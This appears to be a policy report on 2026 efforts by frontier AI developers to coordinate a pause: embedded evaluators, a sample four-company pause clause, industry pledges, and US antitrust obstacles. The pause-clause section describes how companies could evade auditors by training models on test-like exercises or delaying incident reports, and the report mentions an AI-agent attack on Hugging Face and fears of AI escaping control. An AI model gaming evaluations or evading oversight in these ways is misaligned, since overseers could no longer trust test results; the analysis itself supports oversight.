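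Critics focused on the evaluators' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently.

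These terms are reasonable for a first study of alignment, and thezvi welcomes them as such, but they are inadequate for verifying a pause. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and the short ones will end before a future pause begins. Transluce's complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is useful because the committee can halt a release.

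METR's separate 11-week study of Anthropic's research pace is good evidence of what access can achieve. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version admitted the overall factor might plausibly exceed two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from its own threshold than it was.

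Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says METR interviewed about 15 employees for the study but didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. A pause agreement could avoid much of the conflict over what Anthropic redacted, because members need to know only whether a company has stopped, and an auditor can tell them that without explaining how the company's models work.

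There may not be enough evaluators even for that. METR has struggled to hire researchers despite its new money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, whose work they found was often wrong or overconfident. Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

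### A pause clause for four companies

Suppose four frontier developers want to pause together if one of them builds a model that is too good at hacking. They could sign a clause like this one, whose numbers are only illustrative:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start and exit | The clause takes effect when all four have signed. A member must give 12 months' notice to leave. |
| Trigger | A model takes over a hardened practice network in at least 3 of 10 runs and then fails a second, different test; or a model breaks into an outside organisation's systems. |
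| Notice | A member tells the auditor within 24 hours of a failed test or break-in, and stops work on that model. The auditor has 7 days to confirm the result and warn the others, who have 3 more days to stop. |
| Scope | Members stop training and releasing any model that has used at least half as much computing power as the failed one, or scores at least half as well on the same test. They use such models internally only for safety work. Existing products continue. |
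| Verifier | One auditor has six people inside each company, weekly computing records and the right to interview any employee. |
| Penalty | Each member puts $5 billion in escrow and loses it if an arbitrator finds a serious breach. |
| Maximum length | 90 days. |
| Restart | From day 30, a member can resume when the auditor accepts its safety case. |

Based on the UK AI Security Institute's figures, both Astra models would have failed the first test. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed, but its part in the Hugging Face attack would still have set off the trigger, which is a good reason to include both routes.

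The second test reduces false alarms, which are more likely in a coalition than in a single company. Suppose each member tests three safe models a year, and each test has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a model. One company alone has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm, but four companies together have a 72% chance. If a model has to fail two tests with unrelated errors, the coalition's chance falls to 11%.

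The 30-day minimum protects the company that reports the danger. Without it, rivals with a good safety case could restart at once while that company was still repairing its model, and nobody would want to report first. The reporting company also stops up to ten days before the others, so the clause could make the others wait that many extra days at the end.

A company could evade the clause by training its model on exercises similar to the auditor's tests so that it doesn't fail them. The auditor therefore has to keep its tests secret and choose when to run them. The company could also delay the 24-hour deadline by being slow to "discover" an incident, so the auditor needs to read the monitoring records directly.

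The limit on computing power gives a company an incentive to train a model just below it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, half the computing power will produce an equally capable model after about seven and a half months, so the auditor would have to lower the limit regularly. The test score provides some protection, but a model still in training may not have a score yet.

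Safety work is another gap in the clause, because some of it also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, makes models both safer and more capable. The clause should cap the computing power used for safety work during a pause. It should also cover subsidiaries, partners and private customers. Otherwise, a member could continue a forbidden training run through a company that never signed, or supply a dangerous model to one client under a confidential contract.

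A member could also dispute the trigger and keep working until an arbitrator rules, by which time the 90 days might be over. The duty to stop therefore has to apply during the dispute. A company that can't make its model safe can also wait for the pause to expire, but few companies would sign if the pause had no maximum length.

The escrow deters cheating only when the expected gain is moderate. With a 90% chance of detection, $5 billion is enough to deter cheating worth up to $4.5 billion, but a company that expected to gain $20 billion would forfeit the money and carry on. The notice period stops a member from leaving during a pause, but a company that expects its decisive model in two years can give notice today.

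## What did the leading developers agree to in 2026?

No frontier developer committed in 2026 to pause if a rival found a danger. Between June and November, the leading companies and their staff made a series of statements about slowing down. Some of these contain real promises, mostly about inspection and internal controls.

| Date | Statement | Status | What companies took on |
|---|---|---|---|
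| 4 June | Essay from the Anthropic Institute | Forecast | Anthropic expected to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Request to the US government | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei's three-step plan, and the replies | Opinion, plus one pledge | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators |
| 29 September | White House accord | Pledge without penalties | Six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
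| November | Paris declaration | Pledge with no clear enforcement | Ten companies promised some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns |
| 30 November | Post by Altman and Brockman | Proposal, plus a pledge of principle | OpenAI said it would sooner never build superintelligence than have people lose control |

### A pause if the others pause

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Favaro and Clark report that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. They warn that models might build their own successors, and that people could then lose control of them.

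Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the essay's pledge. Anthropic said it would help build systems for checking that developers around the world had stopped. If such systems existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

This is a forecast with two conditions, neither of which Anthropic can meet alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a further requirement, that well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to agree. Anthropic could therefore turn down a pause among American companies without contradicting its essay. In June, Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always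 refuse.

That seems right about the pause, but Anthropic also took on work that doesn't depend on its rivals, namely research on verification and months of meetings with governments, researchers and other AI companies. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the essay appeared only days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares.

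### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but asked nothing of the signatories' employers. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now.

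On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously. Figures quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggest that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. These percentages rely on rough staff totals from LinkedIn, but the difference is large. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Musk's xAI was missing from the list.

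Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI was more guarded, placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and saying it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The signatories disagreed about who should build the tools for slowing AI research, and even about whether anyone should use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports some of their reservations. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panic. Since Sawyer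 could sign despite this doubt, the statement is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but not that they would support any particular pause.

Some politicians wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework.

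### The three steps, and who endorsed them

Eight days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. What had changed his mind, he wrote, was the speed at which AI was helping to build AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

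- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company lets them in. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei said that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his options from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, shared testing before release, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

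Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research would greatly reduce the danger. But he treats the lead over China, usually 12 months or less, as the limit on any slowdown. By his figures, American companies probably couldn't gain the time he wants by coordinating among themselves. They would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

By Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time, and the other leaders replied the same day. About an hour later Musk, whose company had been missing from the July statement, wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit him to any of the steps. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. He also called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction and that "the details need working through".

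By the evening, four leaders had endorsed slower development and two had promised to let evaluators in, but nobody had proposed a specific pace. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks neither company has fully kept the promise about evaluators.

Two days later, according to 李 in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, Altman said OpenAI had begun writing safety cases before starting any reinforcement learning run that it expected to raise capability significantly, and that he wanted other frontier companies to do the same. He described pacing as going slower than the technology allows.

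### Talks about a standards body

Altman had hinted at a joint plan before Amodei's essay came out. He told Oreskovic (2026) in an interview, published as *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body, and that working groups were still meeting in mid-September.

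Anthropic wanted a limited government waiver from competition law, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies could work together on safety without one, according to Business Today. Altman told his staff that the laboratories should set up the body even if the US government took no part. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also called for linked national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead.

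There is little sign that the talks produced a standard by December. On 30 November, OpenAI still didn't know whether other laboratories' standards were comparable to its own. The Frontier Model Forum already gives several of these companies a place to compare practices, so a new body would be most useful if it defined when a member has to stop work and which other members' models are similar enough that work on them has to stop too.

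### The White House accord

The US government had been meeting the leading developers since at least early August, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia went to the White House to discuss regulating frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). President Trump had no interest in a slowdown. In September he called the safety concerns a hoax and attacked Anthropic and OpenAI on social media for trying to limit development.

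Two weeks later he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others use. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

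1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

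The only thing the companies promised to do together was meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord's opening principle makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is nearly the opposite of forming a coalition.

The accord contains no penalties, no limit on the pace of development and no duty to pause. The closest provision to a pause trigger is the duty to fix problems, which a company can do while training continues. OpenAI was in the middle of its 11-day halt when Brockman signed, but it would still have complied with the accord if it had kept its most capable models running while it repaired the network.

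Companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because the accord asks for an independent assessment but not for assessors to have anything like an employee's access.

The text leaves room for later laws, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, explains how the Federal Trade Commission could also enforce a public promise of this kind, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. For example, it could act against a company that announced an independent audit and never arranged one. It couldn't enforce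 a pause that no company had promised.

The signatories saw the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step. It probably was a step for Meta and xAI, since neither had promised to admit evaluators in September, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord requires.

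### A promise to shut things down

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is less famous but comes closer to a duty to stop. Six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, backed it in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies committed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down their systems when things go wrong.

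A commitment to shut down a system that has already gone wrong has an incident trigger, and most companies would presumably shut it down anyway. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

OpenAI proposed its own common rules on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman base their proposal on the idea that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, though these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

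The second of these principles amounts to a danger-triggered pause that would apply to the whole industry, and it puts the burden of proof on developers. At the first threshold, they would have to be able to reliably monitor what their models do, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Altman and Brockman suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A perplexity of 4 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options.

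The perplexity threshold has problems as a shared tripwire, and InfoCom reports that Pachocki, whose essay of 22 November led to the proposal, admits two of them. Laboratories' scores are hard to compare, probably in part because companies divide text differently. A model that gives a whole word a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16 on that word. If its software splits the word into two pieces and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Perplexity also misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without approaching the threshold, so detecting such a change would depend heavily on the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside it. OpenAI also calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

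OpenAI did make one commitment of its own, that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control over its future. It asked the other leading developers to commit to the same. This binds OpenAI to very little for now, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether control was at risk. The post leaves open who would enforce the limits. Altman described it in Mint's *People must remain in control of future* as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

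### A coalition, or a race with better manners?

After the September essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know they were after favourable regulation or trying to influence the midterm elections. Sacks is hardly neutral, but this is a reasonable test, and judging by their release dates, the companies don't seem to be passing it.

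Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. So three of the four companies whose leaders had endorsed slower development released new frontier models within the same ten days.

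Fundraising by OpenAI and Anthropic also suggests that neither company was preparing for a smaller role in the race. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic raised its $81 billion seven weeks later.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because developers had probably begun work on most of the autumn's models before September, and they sign contracts for computing power years ahead. An agreement to slow down in September might therefore not have affected releases until 2027. New money can also pay for serving customers or for safety work. The dates do rule out an immediate slowdown.

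The suspicion that this talk helped to sell shares applies mainly to Anthropic. It published its June essay days after its confidential filing, and Amodei announced the delay to its next model 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds were buying too. Tech Trenches found that the company's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining by more than a month. The prospectus described the delay as a risk to revenue, but after the listing the company presented it as an example of leadership.

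But the talk may have been both sincere and convenient. A sales pitch doesn't explain the replies, because OpenAI put off its listing, and Google and Meta were already publicly traded. Even in Anthropic's case, the prospectus is a reason to believe the delay is real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

A better test of a coalition is whether the others stop when one company does. No rival is known to have matched OpenAI's halt in September, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay with a proposal but no delay of its own. By that test, the developers had no coalition on the pace of development by early December.

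The leading developers began to reach an agreement on inspection. Anthropic promised unconditionally to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI matched the promise in less than three hours, and both companies had evaluators at work or under contract by the end of November. Admitting evaluators takes time and risks exposing some secrets, but a company can do it without losing its lead, which is probably why this was the step that spread.

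Verification could still affect the pace of AI development, because Anthropic's June forecast depended on being able to verify what rivals do. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the actual one. METR's researchers already have access inside the company that should let them see when pretraining begins. If Anthropic let them publish the date, rivals could verify the pause before deciding whether to match it.

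## Does competition law allow developers to agree to pause?

Even if developers could verify one another's pauses, agreeing to pause might break the law. Under US competition (antitrust) law, a company may stop work on its own or because a statute requires it. A binding agreement among rivals to stop together is probably illegal, or at least risky enough that a careful lawyer would advise against signing it. No court has ruled on a pause in AI development, so this answer relies on how judges have treated other industries.

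### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". An understanding between rivals can break this law even if they sign nothing. According to a Justice Department manual cited by Felstead, a legal researcher, the agreement itself is the offence in a criminal case, even if nobody has acted on it.

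Companies that only watch one another and behave alike haven't made an agreement. If OpenAI stopped training and Google then decided for its own reasons to stop too, that alone wouldn't break Section 1. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007).

Read literally, the Act would prohibit many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Once a court finds that such an agreement exists, it won't consider the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

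If three cement makers agree to shut their kilns every August to give their workers a holiday, a court won't consider whether the workers needed one. If they instead pay for a shared laboratory to test cement, the court will consider whether the laboratory does competition more good than harm.

A joint pause looks more like the closed kilns, because developers who would otherwise compete to build and sell better models agree to stop. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output, like agreements to fix prices, as illegal per se.

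The same case may also help developers, because the Court applied the rule of reason to the football agreement on the grounds that a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some rules. But the comparison with sport is weak, since developers can build and sell models without agreeing on anything. Felstead notes that judges may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to kinds of arrangement they have little experience with, and an AI pause is one.

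The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Suppose 40 million people pay $20 a month for chatbots, and a three-month pause makes their subscriptions worth 5% less than they would have been. The subscribers lose $120 million, so the companies would owe them $360 million. If the pause lasts a year and the loss is 20%, the companies would owe $5.76 billion. The leading developers could survive either judgment, but a longer pause creates a much larger legal risk.

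### Why safety is a difficult defence

Under the rule of reason, developers could at least explain why they paused. But a court might not count safety as a benefit, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and that an industry couldn't overrule that decision by showing that competition was dangerous.

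The developers' argument is very similar, with speed in place of price. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient because the dangers of AI are catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. The second reason doesn't seem very strong, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the danger is a better distinction, and so is the narrowness of a danger-triggered pause, because the engineers' ban was permanent and covered safe projects as well as dangerous ones.

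Developers could also argue that safety benefits competition, because customers won't buy models they can't trust or because a disaster would destroy the market. That argument fits the law better, but developers would have to prove that a pause would leave customers with better products. The people most at risk may also not be customers.

### How the risk depends on the kind of pause

**A lone pause** carries the least antitrust risk because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026 raise little concern. The legal status of its old promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it is less clear. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the other project would presumably have to consent to the help, and the two companies would then have an agreement that reduces output.

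**A mutual agreement** carries the most legal risk because each company promises its rivals that it will hold back products. A court could treat it as illegal per se.

A shared auditor reduces the legal risk somewhat, because each company signs a contract with the auditor instead of with its rivals. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. If the contracts removed that link, each developer would stop only when its own model failed, and the pause would no longer be joint.

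A legal duty to pause largely removes the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. A government request doesn't have that effect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it. The White House Accord of September 2026 therefore wouldn't protect signatories that used their regular meetings to agree on a slower pace.

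### The features that make a pause work also prove the agreement

In the four-company pause clause described earlier, the 24-hour notice, weekly computing records and $5 billion escrow give each company good reason to believe that the others will stop. These terms would also give a plaintiff nearly all the evidence needed to prove a case. Plaintiffs suing a secret cartel often have to infer its existence from suspicious prices, but these four companies would have written down the agreement, its members, the restriction and the penalty for leaving.

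If the companies remove the notice, verification and penalties, they reduce the legal risk but go back to guessing whether their rivals will stop, a dilemma Felstead calls the real quagmire.

Public verification without mutual promises might partly avoid the competition-law problem, because each developer could decide for itself how to respond to a rival's confirmed pause. Holland & Knight notes that embedded evaluators don't require competitors to coordinate. This may be another reason inspection spread among developers in 2026 and pausing didn't.

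But a series of public statements can become an understanding. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If three rivals had then paused on the same day, a plaintiff could have described Anthropic's statement as an offer and the pauses as acceptance. The companies would have had to persuade a court that each had decided independently.

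### The lawsuit of September 2026

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made roughly this accusation in a lawsuit on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing. They sued the companies behind those products in a federal court in Northern California and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

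The plaintiffs say the companies reached an agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the coordination back to the July statement on pacing. They claim slower development will harm them by making their subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is "too dangerous". This argument closely follows *Professional Engineers*.

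The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but they complain that the companies arranged a slowdown among themselves. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies govern its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The public evidence for an agreement looks weak, since the July statement contained no request to the companies and the September replies did not specify a pace. Subscribers will also find it hard to show that they lost much from a slowdown, because three of the companies released new frontier models in November. The case could become stronger if private messages contain more specific promises.

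The court hadn't decided by mid-November whether the companies broke the law. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, tried to separate itself from the case and send the claims against it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because the companies must pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal documents.

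### Do developers need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate talks between developers, or at least permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

They may both be right, because they seem to have meant different activities. OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared to concern cooperation on safety and to include no broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Developers can probably share information about attacks or test one another's models under existing law. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Amodei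 also wanted limits on the rate of progress, which are much closer to a limit on output.

A waiver from the president or the antitrust agencies would give developers only partial protection. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Only Congress could reliably protect developers from all three.

Current and former officials were mostly unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want protection from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Senator Josh Hawley said there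 was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, was more open. He offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, but said in mid-September that none had asked to, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

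### Could safety become a cover for collusion?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because companies can profit from pausing together.

Suppose the three leading developers agree not to release a better model for a year. None has to cut the price of its current model to compete with a newer one, and each saves the cost of the next training run. If they also persuade the government to apply the same limit to everyone, a smaller company can't overtake them. They could set the limit just above their own best models, or require safety tests that only a very rich company can afford.

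To agree on a pause, developers may also need to reveal commercial plans, such as what they are training and when they intend to release it. Knowing each other's plans would help them avoid competing even after the pause ended. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues that exchanges between rivals about future prices, output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". This concern could still be valid even though the firm has an interest in keeping the market open to the companies it funds.

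A danger-triggered pause is harder to abuse than a general agreement to go slower. An outside tester can decide when it starts, the contract can limit its length, and the auditor can withhold prices and release dates from the members. These rules don't entirely remove the temptation to abuse a pause, because companies may still prefer an auditor that is slow to let them restart. Felstead wants clearer protection for safety cooperation but opposes a general exemption from competition law, and would require conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

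### Possible remedies

| Remedy | Who must act | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Does it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | No, though it may persuade a court | Only if the agencies include one |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, at the companies' request | No | Only the plan in the request |
| Existing law on joint research | Nobody | No, but it can reduce damages | No |
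| Statutory exemption | Congress | Yes, for the conduct it covers | Only if Congress includes one |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Largely | Yes, as far as the duty extends |

**Agency guidance** is probably the easiest to obtain. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions.

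Some safe harbours would not help with a pause. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to restore a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together have no more than 20% of the market, and to add one for joint research with a 25% limit. A pause has to include the leading developers to be useful, and their combined share would almost certainly exceed both limits.

The Justice Department was also considering an update to its 2014 joint statement with the FTC on cybersecurity, which explained that companies could usually share technical information about threats without breaking antitrust law. An AI version could let a developer warn its rivals that a model had escaped or found a new kind of attack, but it wouldn't necessarily let the companies agree to stop training in response.

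**A business review letter** is more specific, because the Justice Department tells companies how it would apply the law to a plan they describe. Four developers could submit a full pause contract, including the trigger, the auditor's role and the maximum length. They would need to submit it well before any danger appeared, since a trigger has to work within days. Private parties could still sue the developers after a favourable letter, and an unfavourable one would probably end the plan.

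**The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** protects companies that do research together. Courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and companies can limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the three-month pause example, this would reduce damages from $360 million to $120 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow restrictions clearly linked to reducing a risk, if they are transparent, temporary and open to review. This would suit a danger-triggered pause fairly well, because the companies could point to the failed test that started it.

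**A statutory exemption** could go further and protect the companies from lawsuits altogether. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does this for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. By September 2026, their proposal was part of the annual defence bill. As reported, the exemption would cover sharing the warning that starts a coordinated pause, but not the pause itself.

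**A legal duty to pause** is the cleanest solution in Felstead's view, though he considers it unlikely soon. Tam reports in *United States* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous AI systems, but none had become law by late November 2026. A duty would protect only the pause it required. If the law demanded a 30-day halt and the companies agreed among themselves to stop for 90, the other 60 days would raise the same legal problem.

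In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needs special protection, and most preferred guidance to an exemption. One wanted prompt replies to requests for business review letters, and warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all, and so wanted explicit guidance. A third said the major developers had already shown that they don't have the right incentives, and preferred regulation. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and gave no totals, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of professional opinion.

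### A pause would also have to satisfy European law

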